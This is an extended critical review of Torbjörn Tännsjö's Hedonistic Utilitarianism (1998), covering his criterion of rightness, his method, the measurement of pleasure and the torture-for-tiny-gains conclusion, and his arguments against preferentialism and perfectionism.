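# Torbjörn Tännsjö's Hedonistic Utilitarianism (1998) and its defence of total hedonism

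## The book and the theory it defends

Hedonistic utilitarianism is the theory that an act is right if and only if no alternative open to the agent would have produced a greater sum of pleasure minus displeasure. It combines hedonism, which holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and displeasure the only thing bad in itself, with the view that people ought to bring about as much value as they can, no matter who enjoys it. Jeremy Bentham stated the theory in the late eighteenth century, John Stuart Mill gave a shorter version, and Henry Sidgwick examined it closely in *The Methods of Ethics*.

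By the 1990s few philosophers held hedonistic utilitarianism. Bernard Williams had predicted in 1973 that people would soon hear no more of utilitarianism, and most of the remaining utilitarians counted satisfied preferences instead of pleasure. Many others thought John Rawls had settled the matter in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He objected that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons, because they add up gains and losses across people as if one life contained them all.

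The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö wrote *Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (1998) because he wanted the theory to be reconsidered. He was born in 1946 and became professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm University in 2002. The Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study (SCAS) profile *Torbjörn Tännsjö* lists books on democracy, world government and coercion in medicine alongside his work in moral theory.

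Tännsjö begins by denying that Rawls refuted utilitarianism. Rawls's difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only where they most benefit the worst off. Tännsjö argues that utilitarians will often agree in practice, since a sum of money does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The two views would differ over people who are severely ill or disabled, on whom a society could spend without limit for tiny gains, but Rawls does not apply his principle to those cases. This argument proves less than Tännsjö hopes, because the views can also conflict when nobody is ill or disabled. Suppose a tax reform would cost each of the poorest people ten pounds a year and give everyone else a thousand. Rawls's principle rules the reform out, but a utilitarian would very likely accept it. Still, Tännsjö wants only to show that the theory deserves attention.

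The book's main claim is modest. Tännsjö believes that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and that it explains the moral judgements we should keep after careful reflection better than any rival does, but he undertakes to defend only the claim that it explains them at least well (p. 3). He thinks that neither side has a knock-down argument. He tries to defeat rival views only in chapters 6 to 8, where he argues that nothing except pleasure has value in itself.

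### The criterion of rightness

On page 31, Tännsjö gives his criterion of rightness, a statement of what makes acts right, leaving open for the moment what makes a world better. If V(x) is the value the whole world would contain if the agent did x, then an act *a* is right if and only if V(*a*) is at least as great as V(*b*) for every act *b* that the agent could have done instead. It is obligatory if V(*a*) is greater than V(*b*) for every such *b*, and wrong if it is not right. When two options tie for best, the agent may do either. On the hedonist view, V is the sum of pleasure minus displeasure.

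In an example with invented numbers, a doctor has one free hour and two patients, Anna and Erik. If she visits Anna, Anna's well-being for the day is 6 and Erik's is 2. If she visits Erik, Anna's is 3 and Erik's is 7. Visiting Erik instead of Anna lowers Anna's well-being by 3 and raises Erik's by 5, a net gain of 2, so visiting Erik is obligatory and visiting Anna would be wrong. The verdict would be the same if visiting Erik gave Anna 1 and Erik 9, because the total is the same and the criterion has no separate term for fairness. Tännsjö addresses whether such numbers correspond to anything real later, in his chapter on measuring pleasure.

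The criterion applies to individual acts, which makes this *act* utilitarianism rather than the view that right acts are those that conform to the best rules. It depends on actual results, so an act with excellent prospects that ends in disaster was wrong. Tännsjö also insists that it covers single, concrete events and not types of act, because of a puzzle that the Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström found in the 1960s. Suppose a man would do harm by telephoning a friend with a dinner invitation and good by sending a card. If he would in fact telephone, then inviting the friend is worse than not inviting him, so he ought not to invite him. Yet he ought to send the card, which is a way of inviting him. Tännsjö's version avoids the puzzle because it judges whatever the man does as one event. If he telephoned, he acted wrongly, since he could have sent the card.

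The solution requires a definite fact about what the man would have done if he had issued an invitation, including how he would have issued it. But David Lewis's and Robert Stalnaker's standard logical accounts of "what would have happened if" do not guarantee that there is such a fact. Tännsjö keeps the assumption based on intuition and lists it among his remaining concerns on page 173.

### Realism, coherence and the case against particularism

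Explaining the truth of moral judgements presupposes that some of them are true. Tännsjö assumes moral realism, the view that some moral judgements are true independently of what anyone thinks. On page 5 he refers the reader to his earlier book *Moral Realism* (1990) for the defence, and SCAS names a later one, *From Reasons to Norms* (2010). The 1990 defence was controversial in Sweden. Lars Bergström (1990), in *Filosofisk tidskrift*, took Tännsjö to hold that we observe moral facts with our ordinary senses and by introspection, so that ethics becomes an empirical science, and complained that he never clearly defined "observation". Readers who reject realism can still follow most of the 1998 book, since some anti-realists also call moral judgements true and false.

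Tännsjö defends a coherentist method, on which moral beliefs are justified when principles and judgements about cases support and explain one another. In this procedure, which Rawls made famous, one starts from firm judgements about cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises whichever fits worse until the principles and judgements cohere.

Particularists think this procedure has nothing to find, because they deny that there are true moral principles. They hold that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another, and that no description of a situation, however detailed, guarantees the same verdict in every situation that fits it. Jonathan Dancy, in *Moral Reasons* (1993), is the purest example. Tännsjö replies that a moral belief is justified only as part of a set of beliefs that explain one another, and that principles do the explaining. Without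 principles, we have only separate verdicts and no reason to trust any of them. He concludes that particularism leads to scepticism, since even if there are moral truths, nobody has a justified belief about them.

Tännsjö considers three attempts to justify moral judgements without general principles. John McDowell compares a kind person's sensitivity to a perceptual skill that yields knowledge without rules. Tännsjö answers that we can check a physician's skill by counting cures, but that no comparable test identifies the moral expert. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin propose to settle hard cases by their likeness to clear ones. On their approach, whether the state should pay for in vitro fertilisation depends on whether it is more like ordinary health care, which the Swedish state pays for, or international adoption, which parents pay for. Tännsjö replies that everything resembles everything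 else in some respect, so without a principle to pick out the respects that matter, each side can say what it likes. Dancy, as Tännsjö reports him, holds that a moral justification is a kind of story that persuades when it sounds right, but a story can sound right and still be false.

Tännsjö concedes that the argument against particularism has full force only against the extreme version. A particularist who grants that cruelty usually counts against an act already has generalisations to reason with. Tännsjö also concedes that the argument does not show any principle to be true. It supports continuing to search for one and accepting particularism only as a last resort. It also supports any theory built on principles, including W. D. Ross's list of several basic duties, as much as it supports utilitarianism.

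Tännsjö himself also points out that to check utilitarianism against a case, we would have to know both that some act was right and that no alternative would have had better results. We never know the second, because an act's results continue indefinitely. He therefore tests the theory indirectly. We can be confident that boiling a child in oil for no particular reason is *not* the best available act, and the theory explains why avoiding it is at least less wrong. We can also often tell which act has the best expected results, and when that act strikes us as the responsible one, the theory explains why. In his last chapter he calls this defence "quite indirect and somewhat shaky", which seems fair.

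The first step is the most open to doubt, because coherentists also begin from judgements about cases. If those judgements have no credibility of their own, arranging them under a principle leaves them doubtful. If they have some, particularists can rely on it too. A principle is easier to test, since it can fail in the next case, whereas a particularist can always reply that the feature mattered only in the last one. That is a real advantage in method, but it is not enough to show that coherentists can have knowledge while particularists are left with scepticism.

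### Clare and blameless wrongdoing

If nobody can find out which acts are right, people cannot use the criterion of rightness to decide what to do. Holly Smith had objected to an earlier version of Tännsjö's theory on this ground, arguing that a principle which cannot guide decisions is no account of rightness. Tännsjö accepts that a criterion of rightness is separate from a method for making decisions. The criterion has to settle whether each act is right and why, while a utilitarian should choose acts by whichever methods seem to give the best results over time.

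A utilitarian with time to think may estimate the value and probability of each outcome and choose the act with the highest expected happiness, but other ways of deciding often work better. Good drivers react without calculating. Someone who has had a few drinks and wonders whether to drive should follow the absolute rule against it, because wishful thinking will distort the calculation. Lovers who keep asking whether a different partner would be better spoil their relationship. A person known for refusing to give in to blackmail attracts fewer threats.

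Tännsjö illustrates this with the example of Clare, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Clare loves her child and gives the child some help when she could have done more good for a stranger. By the criterion, she acts wrongly. But she acts from a loving character, and without that love she would do less good over her life as a whole. She was right to become the person she is, so she deserves no blame. Parfit calls such cases blameless wrongdoing.

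Dancy objects that the category is unstable. If Clare had helped the stranger, she would have had different motives, and by hypothesis those motives are worse on the whole. The world would therefore not have been better, and by the utilitarian's own criterion she did the right thing. Parfit replied that we should ask what would have happened if Clare, exactly as she was, had acted differently. Tännsjö cannot accept this, because his criterion counts everything that would have been different, including Clare's character. He instead disputes Dancy's account of what would have happened. The nearest alternative to what Clare did, he argues, is a single lapse, in which she helps the stranger against her inclinations and then goes on loving her child as before.

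Invented numbers can illustrate where Dancy and Tännsjö disagree. Suppose Clare's help is worth 5 to her child and 8 to the stranger, and losing her loving character would subtract 100 over the years. Dancy compares 5 with 8 minus 100, so helping the child is better. Tännsjö leaves out the 100 and compares 5 with 8, which makes helping the stranger better.

Tännsjö is surely correct about most parents, since people do sometimes act out of character without becoming someone else. But he also grants (p. 130) that if the nearest Clare who helps the stranger is a *very* different person, then the actual Clare could not have helped the stranger, so she had no better option and did nothing wrong. Oddly, then, a parent with ordinary devotion does wrong, while one too devoted to lapse does right. His term for the lapse itself, "blameful rightdoing", is also odd. He says blame is a means of strengthening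 moral character, but it is hard to believe that scolding Clare for one act of generosity to a stranger would do much good.

Dancy's other complaint is that love cannot survive the thought that its value lies in its results. Tännsjö answers from his own life. He fell in love with his wife and did not choose her on utilitarian grounds. He thinks it good that people have characters capable of such love, and he still loves her despite feeling some guilt about strangers he might have helped instead. His example shows that love can survive such thoughts, which is enough to answer the claim that it *must* erode. He adds that a theory that is dangerous to believe might still be true.

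### How much the theory demands

Many people who refuse to make great sacrifices for strangers are in Clare's position: their families would suffer, and their good character stops them. But in chapter 11 Tännsjö describes a woman with no family or other responsibilities, not very keen on living, who could save five people by giving up her own life and declines. According to common sense, the sacrifice would be admirable but not required. Under the theory, she acts wrongly, and Tännsjö can find no sound decision method that would excuse her. He concludes that common sense is too lenient here and that we should revise it.

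J. L. Mackie had warned that a morality nobody will follow brings morality into contempt. Tännsjö replies that people *can* make heavy sacrifices even if they mostly will not, and that they resent pointless demands more than heavy ones. In wars and epidemics, many accept great burdens because they see the reason for them. Mackie himself had suggested that preachers set unattainable ideals to get people to move some way towards them, and Tännsjö is content with that. He adds that common sense also permits too much sacrifice, since it allows people to throw away their lives for a trivial benefit to others, which is wrong on his theory.

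The comparison with war is weaker than it looks, because soldiers and quarantined families usually bear burdens that others share under common rules, while the woman would act alone. The case also weakens the book's main claim. Tännsjö promised to explain the judgements that survive reflection, and for a great many people this one does. Coherentism allows him to discard it, but each time he settles a conflict this way, the theory gets a little less support from agreeing with the judgements that remain.

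### Reception

Reviews of the book as a whole are hard to find. The journal *Utilitas* published one, *Torbjörn Tännsjö Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2000), but it has no public abstract, so the reviewer's verdict is not openly available. There is little other evidence of how the book was received. The Portobello Bookshop's page for *Hedonistic Utilitarianism* carries an endorsement from J. J. C. Smart, who called the defence "candid and forthright", but Smart was a leading utilitarian who had commented on the manuscript, and so was not a neutral judge. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists 40 citations of the book, which is a rough measure at best. Tännsjö himself later became bolder. According to Charlotte Newey's review of *Taking Life*, his 2015 book on the ethics of killing, its central claim is that act utilitarianism *best* explains our considered intuitions on that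 subject. In 1998 he already believed the same about morality in general, but set out to defend only the weaker claim that the theory gives a "good" explanation.

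## Torturing one person for gains nobody notices: how pleasure is measured

The sum for Anna and Erik assumed that well-being comes in amounts and one person's gain can offset another's loss. In chapter 5 Tännsjö tries to say what those amounts are. By the end of the chapter he accepts that it could be right to torture one happy person so that an enormous number of others, who all live very good lives, each briefly gain an unnoticeable amount of well-being. He calls this the ultra repugnant conclusion, a name Derek Parfit suggested to him.

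### Pleasure as a felt quality

Tännsjö takes well-being to be something people feel (p. 64). Every experience feels good or bad to some degree, and he calls this its hedonic tone. A good feeling makes it reasonable to wish for the experience to continue, but he does not identify the tone with that wish.

Parfit and James Griffin denied that pleasures share any such quality. Parfit compared the pleasures of quenching a great thirst, hearing music, working out a hard problem, reading a tragic play and knowing that one's child is doing well, and found no distinctive quality common to them. Griffin asked what single mental state is common to eating, reading, working, creating and helping. He also cited Freud, who refused all drugs except aspirin when he was ill and in pain at the end of his life, because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly. Griffin doubted that Freud was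 comparing amounts of one feeling.

Tännsjö replies that hedonists do not rank activities. Each occasion of reading or eating has whatever tone it has, and people become aware of the tone when it changes for better or worse. Freud's choice shows only that not everyone is a hedonist (pp. 66–67). *Narrow Hedonism* (Tännsjö 2007) sharpens the reply by assigning the tone to a person's whole experience at a moment, not to the separate pleasures within it, so Tännsjö no longer has to add together all the pleasures and pains a person has at once. He plots a day of his life as a single line. It dips when the alarm clock rings, rises with the coffee, falls when he reads about a famine and again when a car knocks down a child, and ends high as he falls asleep. The area between the line and the axis is the day's total. Music and good news about one's child need have nothing in common except a tendency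 to push the line up.

This answers the objection as Parfit and Griffin put it, but leaves open whether there is such a line. Tännsjö mostly appeals to the reader's ability to answer the question "How are you?" People can answer it, but perhaps they do so by considering how much they like the state they are in. In 1998 Tännsjö thought little depended on this, and said in a note that he could have stated his argument with pleasure defined by the desire to go on having an experience. By 2007 he thought such definitions had the explanation backwards, since we like a state because it feels pleasant. He gives no further reason to agree to readers who cannot tell the feel apart from the liking.

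### Edgeworth's unit and felt time

Tännsjö takes his unit from the economist Francis Edgeworth, who proposed in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) to count the smallest increases in pleasure that a person can perceive. Tännsjö calls these steps hedons. For each person *i* and moment *t*, *n*(*i*, *t*) is the number of just noticeable steps between the person's states with and without a change, with a minus sign if the change is for the worse. If several routes lead from one state to the other, the route with the most steps is used. The value of the change is the sum of *n*(*i*, *t*) over every person and every moment. In an invented example, an aspirin that lifts one person by 4 steps for 300 moments is worth 1,200 hedons.

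Tännsjö defines a moment as the shortest time in which the person can notice a change, so he sums pleasure over felt time rather than clock time. If two equally intense pleasures each last ten seconds, the one that the person divides into more moments contains more hedons. Tännsjö finds this plausible, and mentions the drowning person who sees their whole life in a last flash, which may be most precious (p. 69).

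Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), argues that we know of no good account of felt time on which felt time matters in itself. In his summary of the paper, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, he considers the theory that experience comes in frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer the more frames it fills. Tännsjö's moments are much like these frames. The only reason Mogensen can think of why more frames would make a pain worse is that the bursts of pain would be packed more densely and so take up more clock time. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the welfare of different species, estimates in a report that there is about a 70 per cent chance that species differ in their experience of time in morally relevant ways, while Mogensen would say 10 to 30 per cent.

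Tännsjö could give up measuring pleasure and pain by felt time and still reach his conclusion. Torture presumably feels longer than it is, so counting felt time makes the victim's loss larger, but the loss remains finite, and the gains of a larger crowd can outweigh it.

### The lawn, and differences nobody notices

Edgeworth's unit causes a problem when many people each lose too little to notice. Suppose an official decides how many people may cross a lawn that others enjoy looking at (p. 71). If one person crosses, nobody sees any damage and the walker gets home sooner. For the same reason, two crossing is better than one, and three is better than two. Yet three crossing is much worse than none, because the damage is visible compared with an untouched lawn, so whichever number the official picks, some other number is better.

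Tännsjö's solution is that each walker does reduce the pleasure of everyone who looks at the lawn, although no one can tell. To use invented numbers, if a walker gains 10 hedons and each of 100 spectators loses a third of one, the spectators lose about 33 hedons in total, so the official should forbid the crossing.

Tännsjö argues that a feeling can get worse without the person noticing. T. M. Scanlon and R. M. Hare had both written that people have direct knowledge of how they feel, and Tännsjö had once rejected unnoticed differences too. He came to think that people do feel what they feel but can make mistakes when they compare two feelings. Further comparisons can expose the mistake. Suppose a person notices no difference between states A and B, and none between B and C, but finds C worse than A. If unnoticed differences were not differences, A would equal B and B would equal C, so A would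 equal C, which is false. B must therefore lie between them. It is worse than A, because A is noticeably better than C and B is not. It is better than C, because A is noticeably better than C but not than B. Such differences are sub-noticeable, though Tännsjö would prefer to call them "only indirectly noticeable" (p. 74).

One could instead deny that "equally good" is transitive, so that A may equal B, and B equal C, without A equalling C. Tännsjö thinks this has unacceptable consequences, and borrows an argument from the Swedish philosopher Sven Danielsson. Suppose that among outcomes x, y and z, Anna notices only that x is better for her than y, Erik only that y is better for him than z, and Clare only that z is better for her than x. If only noticed differences count, and an outcome is better when it is better for someone and worse for nobody, then x beats y and y beats z, yet z beats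 x. Every choice is then wrong, because another outcome is always better.

The economists Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, offer a less demanding solution than Tännsjö expected. In their model, "better than" is transitive but "no better or worse than" is not, for both individuals and society. Their axiom covers only changes to a single person's goods: society prefers such a change exactly when that person does, and is indifferent when that person cannot tell the difference. The axiom therefore does not imply that society should prefer taking an unnoticed cent from everyone to make one person rich, a scheme that would produce cycles like Danielsson's. From this axiom they derive Edgeworth's rule that one person's just noticeable step counts the same as another's. Their model concerns consumers' preferences rather than pleasure,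 but its structure carries over and weakens Tännsjö's claim that a utilitarian must give every sub-noticeable difference a definite value.

### The smallest difference as the unit

Tännsjö takes the smallest sub-noticeable difference as his unit and gives each one the same moral weight, rather than keeping Edgeworth's unit and counting sub-noticeable differences as fractions of it. His reason is fairness (p. 76). Suppose two people undergo the same improvement, made up of two of these smallest steps, but one notices both steps and the other notices only a single change. Edgeworth's unit gives the first person 2 and the second 1, while Tännsjö's gives each of them 2, so nobody's improvement counts for less because they are a poor judge of their own feelings.

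This requires that there be a smallest difference. Tännsjö conjectures that there is, but admits that no experiment could settle it, since one could always blame a failed test on the equipment. Argenziano and Gilboa give some reason to doubt it. Psychologists typically call a difference noticeable when people identify the greater of two stimuli 75 per cent of the time. Argenziano and Gilboa think it natural to assume that as this threshold falls towards 50 per cent, pure chance, the difference needed to meet it shrinks towards zero. In that case there is no smallest difference, and Tännsjö would have to go back to Edgeworth's unit and its fractions.

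Both units favour people with richer feelings. Kenneth Arrow objected that on Edgeworth's proposal people who make finer discriminations would count for more. Tännsjö replies that his own version favours people who feel more, whether or not they notice it, and that hedonists should welcome this. Edgeworth's own use of the idea shows its danger. According to Baccini's *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), Edgeworth ranked beings by their capacity for pleasure, so that a famous gorilla named Mr Pongo did not "count for one", and then applied the same reasoning to human classes, giving the cultivated man an advantage over the pauper. Nothing in Tännsjö's theory supports these claims about who feels more, but if they were true, he would have to accept the unequal distribution that follows.

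Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a milder case, in which a connoisseur and a layperson share two bottles of wine and the rule gives the better one to the connoisseur. They answer that a society that looks ahead may do better to educate the layperson's palate. This is a good answer where people can learn, but it doesn't help someone whose feelings have been permanently dulled by illness.

### Where the sum turns

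The torture case can now be worked out by arithmetic, here with invented numbers. Suppose torture and imprisonment leave a woman 1,000 of the smallest steps below where she would otherwise have been, for a million moments. She loses 1,000 × 1,000,000, or one billion, units. Everyone else gains one step for one moment, which is one unit each. If 999,999,999 people gain, the torture is wrong, because her loss exceeds their total gain by one unit. If exactly a billion gain, the agent may do either. If one more person gains, and these are the only two options, the agent is obliged to have her tortured. If the torture were ten times worse, the turning point would be ten billion people. For any finite amount of suffering, some number of these small gains would outweigh it.

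Tännsjö finds the conclusion unwelcome but thinks the theory survives it (p. 77). He does not say that anyone will ever face this choice. He attributes part of people's discomfort to the general unfairness of making one person suffer for others, which utilitarians have always had to live with, and the rest to our inability to imagine very large numbers. The sum of the gains is enormous even if it does not seem so to us, and each unnoticed gain is still a real difference in somebody's experience.

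The point about imagination is a good reply to someone who thinks a billion is too few, but a poor one to someone who thinks no number would be enough, because that person is not estimating a quantity. We are also bad at imagining months of torture, and imagining it better would make the torture harder to accept.

A better argument for Tännsjö's side proceeds by small steps. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, defends the parallel claim about harms. Replacing one terrible pain with a great many slightly milder ones makes things worse, and after enough such replacements the pains are only specks of dust in the eye. To reject the conclusion, one must hold that at some point a single pain is worse than any number of milder ones. Someone replying to the post accepts this, and points out that a trillion low-frequency radio waves cannot displace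 an electron as one gamma ray can. The analogy fails because no utilitarian thinks that the specks combine into an agony that somebody feels. Tännsjö says outright that nobody experiences the sum (p. 72). Still, such a cut-off is not absurd, and some people will find it easier to believe than the alternative.

Tännsjö's case is also harder to accept than the one about specks, because he trades agony for extra pleasure rather than relief from pain. A critic writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering makes this point about similar examples, and finds torture for "micro pleasures" the more repugnant of the two.

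Dropping the sub-noticeable differences would not help Tännsjö. Argenziano and Gilboa's rule still adds up whole noticeable steps, so a gain of one noticeable step for each of enough people would also outweigh the torture. The problem comes from adding small gains across people, and it is only more striking when nobody notices the gains.

### Ohlsson's principle

The Swedish philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson argued in *The Moral Import of Evil* (1979) that it is never right to kill, torture or degrade one happy person to make other very happy people even happier, however many they are. Tännsjö (1980), in *Är nyttemoralen orättvis?* ("Is utilitarianism unjust?"), describes the idea as a "welfare floor" below which nobody may push a person with a good life merely to improve lives that are already good.

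Tännsjö's counterexample in that review is about Adam and Eve. If they have children, humanity will fill the earth and live very well, except that one person will at some point be killed. If they do not, there will be no humanity. Tännsjö thinks they should obviously have children, and that Ohlsson's principle seems to forbid it. Ohlsson had tried to exempt choices about who will exist, which Tännsjö called ad hoc. Perhaps it is, but the torture case does not concern who will exist, so Ohlsson's principle can still forbid the torture. Ordinary risks are a more serious problem for Ohlsson. A town of contented people that keeps its roads open for pleasure trips can be nearly certain that somebody will die as a result, and few would call that unjust. Ohlsson would need to explain why this is not a sacrifice of the kind he forbids.

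In 1980 Tännsjö was less sure of his own side. He thought that Ohlsson's cases would threaten utilitarianism only if an immense number of happy people became *much* happier, and even then he hesitated over whether to sacrifice the one. By 1998 he accepted the sacrifice for gains that nobody notices. A more recent argument supports Ohlsson's side. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) sets out an argument from intuitively plausible principles that, when we compare populations, some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can make up for it.

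### Adding pleasures across people

All of this assumes that one person's step equals another's. Tännsjö concedes that this is a "normative stipulation" and not something we discover (p. 69). One could stipulate instead that the best and worst possible states are worth the same for every being, which would make each step count for more in a being with fewer steps between those states.

Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, think the sum of different people's pleasure has no meaning. They measure a person's pleasure by trading intensity against clock time. This gives a natural zero, since an episode that lasts no time has no value, but no natural unit. In their example, Peter has 5 units of pleasure in outcome A and 4 in B, while Paul has 2 in A and 3 in B. The totals tie at 7. If we measure Peter's pleasure in units a hundredth of the size, A wins by 502 to 403, although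 nobody's pleasure has changed. They propose multiplying instead of adding. B then wins by 12 to 10, and after the change of units by 1,200 to 1,000, so the ranking stays the same. But they find no sensible way to combine one group's pleasure with another group's pain, which the torture case requires.

If Skyrms and Narens are right, Tännsjö's calculation gives no answer, rather than a wrong one. To show this, a critic has to argue that no exchange rate between people is correct, not just that we do not know the rate. If each of the victim's steps were worth a thousand of anyone else's, the invented example would still have a turning point, at a trillion people instead of a billion.

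In *The Pursuit of Happiness*, a review of Narens and Skyrms's book of the same name, Bykvist and Gustafsson (2023) reject both multiplying people's well-being together and the book's other suggestion, that comparisons between people are mere conventions. Suppose Alice and Bob can each have a well-being of 6 for certain, or share a gamble that is equally likely to give them 9 each or 1 each. The gamble lowers each person's expected well-being from 6 to 5. Yet if we multiply their well-being within each outcome and then average the results, the gamble scores 41 and the certain option 36.

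As for convention, they point out that some comparisons are plainly true. If I feel pleasure and you feel displeasure, I feel more pleasure than you do. Such comparisons of level also settle some comparisons of difference. If the tortured woman starts out happier than any of the others will ever be, and ends up more miserable than any of them ever was, she loses more than any one of them gains. This reasoning is sound but not enough for Tännsjö, who needs to know *how many times* more she loses.

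Bykvist and Gustafsson mention a method that could supply such ratios, which is to assume that a given type of life is equally good for whoever lives it and then rank lotteries over types of life. In the case of torture, we would have to decide whether some chance of being tortured is so small that an unnoticed moment of extra pleasure would make up for it. Many people seem to accept similar trades when they drive across town for a slightly better dinner. But someone who thinks that no number of trivial pleasures can outweigh torture may also reject any trade that risks torture for an unnoticed pleasure, and the method cannot produce its numbers unless some such trade is accepted. Skyrms and Narens grant that the corresponding assumption in their own measure is psychologically questionable.

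A critic can resist Tännsjö's argument without denying his assumption that "better than" is transitive. Parfit later suggested that when two things differ greatly in quality, they may be only imprecisely comparable, so that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, discusses this proposal as a way to compare populations without giving up transitivity, and argues that it has unwelcome implications. A critic could say that the torture and the crowd's tiny gains are also only imprecisely comparable, in which case adding one more person to the crowd need not make the gains outweigh the torture. Tännsjö cannot say this while he keeps his unit, because when two amounts are whole numbers of equal steps, either one is larger or they are equal.

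## The carpenter and the experience machine: why only pleasure counts

Adding up pleasure and displeasure settles which act is right only if nothing else has intrinsic value, meaning value apart from what it leads to. Tännsjö defends the claim that nothing else does against three rival views. Preferentialism is his name for the view that a life goes better the more the person's preferences are satisfied. Perfectionists hold that a life goes well by reaching objective goals, such as knowledge or achievement, whatever the person wants or feels. Idealists believe that some things, such as beauty, are good without being good for anybody.

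### Repairing preferentialism

Tännsjö suspects that economists favour preferentialism because they can infer preferences from choices, while pleasure is elusive. He replies that we have no reason to expect value to be easy to measure (p. 94).

Hardly anyone defends preferentialism without modifying it. One approach is to idealise preferences, as the economist John Harsanyi did by counting only those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned as carefully as possible. The other is to exclude some preferences altogether. Richard Brandt, following Mill, ignored preferences that are not about the person's own life. On this view, a wife who washes her husband's clothes purely from duty gains nothing by getting to do it. Harsanyi also excluded preferences that stem from sadism, envy and malice.

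Tännsjö argues that these repairs lead away from preferentialism, towards hedonism or perfectionism. Take someone who likes pop music but would prefer classical music if they had a better-trained ear. It would be silly to give this person a string quartet now. A careful preferentialist asks what the person's ideal self would want for them as they are, which may be more complex pop music to educate their taste. The reason for educating it could be that they will enjoy more, which is a hedonist reason, or that they will develop their talents, which is a perfectionist one. Replying only that the ideal self prefers it revives the complaint that we are satisfying somebody else's preferences. Tännsjö makes a similar argument about eliminating certain preferences. He thinks we ignore the wife's dutiful preference because satisfying it brings her neither enjoyment nor perfection, and that those who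 exclude malicious preferences are already judging lives by a standard the person may not share.

Desire theorists do drift towards objective theories. Bykvist (2010), in *Utilitarianism*, suggests adding objective elements to a desire theory to make it viable. But hedonists drift too. According to a review of Fred Feldman's *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Feldman repairs hedonism against one objection after another until some versions give nearly the same verdicts as Moore's anti-hedonist view. Perhaps all theories of value converge when their defenders try to fit the same judgements. A preferentialist can also set the wife's duty aside without borrowing from another theory, because a theory of how well her life goes should count only her preferences about her life.

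### Can wanting something make it good?

Tännsjö's main objection to preferentialism is what he calls "the argument from explanatory impotence", which he found in Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams. He thinks we explain why something is good by bringing it under a principle that picks out what makes it good. He is sure, for example, that it is good for him to sail far out in the Stockholm archipelago late in the autumn. "Because it fills him with contentment" could explain why, and so could "because it fulfils him". The preferentialist's answer, "because he wants to", could not, since he wants to sail because it is good for him.

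This is persuasive when people have reasons for what they want, but less so in the case of a collector who longs to complete a set of worthless stamps. The collector hasn't noticed anything good about the complete set that others have missed, and the longing seems to be part of why completing it is good for the collector.

The Swedish philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a different reply. If we want the rainforest to survive for its own sake, then its survival has value, rather than our getting what we want. Our preferences are the source of that value, but the forest's own features explain why it is good. Tännsjö objects that this is really a list of good things joined to a theory about where values come from. Responding to a draft of Tännsjö's chapter in *Värde grundat på preferens* ("Value based on preference"), Rabinowicz (1996) doubted that anyone can sharply separate a theory of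 what is valuable from a theory of what value is. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) side with Tännsjö. They point out that, on Rabinowicz's view, our actual preferences could make a world good even if it contained no preferences, so the view is not about anybody's welfare. That seems right, but it only reclassifies the view and does not refute it.

Tännsjö concedes that his argument does not refute one version of preferentialism (p. 92). Its defenders attribute value to the whole state of affairs in which he wants something and gets it, rather than claiming that his wanting to sail makes sailing good. Satisfaction then explains value in the same way as pleasure does for hedonists.

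Tännsjö has three other complaints about this version. It implies that getting their way is good for people even when they never find out, which he thinks nobody would accept on calm reflection. It also implies that people should acquire strong preferences that are easy to satisfy, which he finds implausible. His best complaint concerns a person whose preferences double in number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has ten equally strong preferences and gets her way on eight, a balance of 6. Later she has twenty and gets her way on sixteen, a balance of 12, but she would rather have her old, simple life back. That wish adds one frustrated preference and lowers the balance to 11, so this version still implies that her new life is far better than the one she prefers.

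The example works against anyone who adds up preferences one at a time. But Parfit had already suggested in *Reasons and Persons* that we might count only preferences about one's life as a whole, and on that version her old life comes out better. Rabinowicz raises a broader objection, that a person who wants to understand relativity theory may not care about having a wish fulfilled. If everything people want is worthless in itself, why should getting it be the only thing of value? Tännsjö cannot freely use this objection, because Rabinowicz adapted it from Joseph Butler's criticism of hedonism, and the person who wants to understand relativity may not be seeking pleasure either.

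### The drug in the birthday cake

Perfectionists disagree about which goals matter, so Tännsjö looks for something their views share. He argues that, for perfectionists, achievements, knowledge and friendships improve a person's life only if they are truly that person's own, which requires autonomy. In his sense, people are autonomous when they do what they decide to do, and decide to do it because they want to. He thinks that perfectionism fails if autonomy has no value in itself.

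Tännsjö first considers the view that we must never override a person's autonomy for their own good. A man dying painfully of lung cancer hopes that death will come soon but refuses a lethal dose because his religion forbids it. His doctor secretly gives him one. Tännsjö believes she acts rightly if there are no bad side-effects, though he admits that most people may doubt it. He appeals to Jonathan Glover, who defended autonomy but was not sure it would have been wrong for a Jew in Nazi Germany to kill his family against their wishes to spare them the death camps. Tännsjö infers that we let strangers choose extreme suffering only because we care less about them. Even if he is right, this shows only that autonomy does not outweigh everything else.

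Tännsjö's example of the carpenter is meant to show that satisfying a person's preferences is worth nothing in itself. The carpenter is retired and lives in a small town, where he gardens and reads philosophy. His two children each visit once a year, and he would like to see them twice as often. He won't travel to them because he refuses to increase his risk of a fatal accident at all, although he knows how small the risk is. A friend, a retired doctor, offers him a harmless drug that would make him react to danger as most people do. He refuses it because it would turn him into someone who travels. She bakes the drug into his birthday cake. After eating it, he loses his fear, realises what she has done and thanks her (p. 104).

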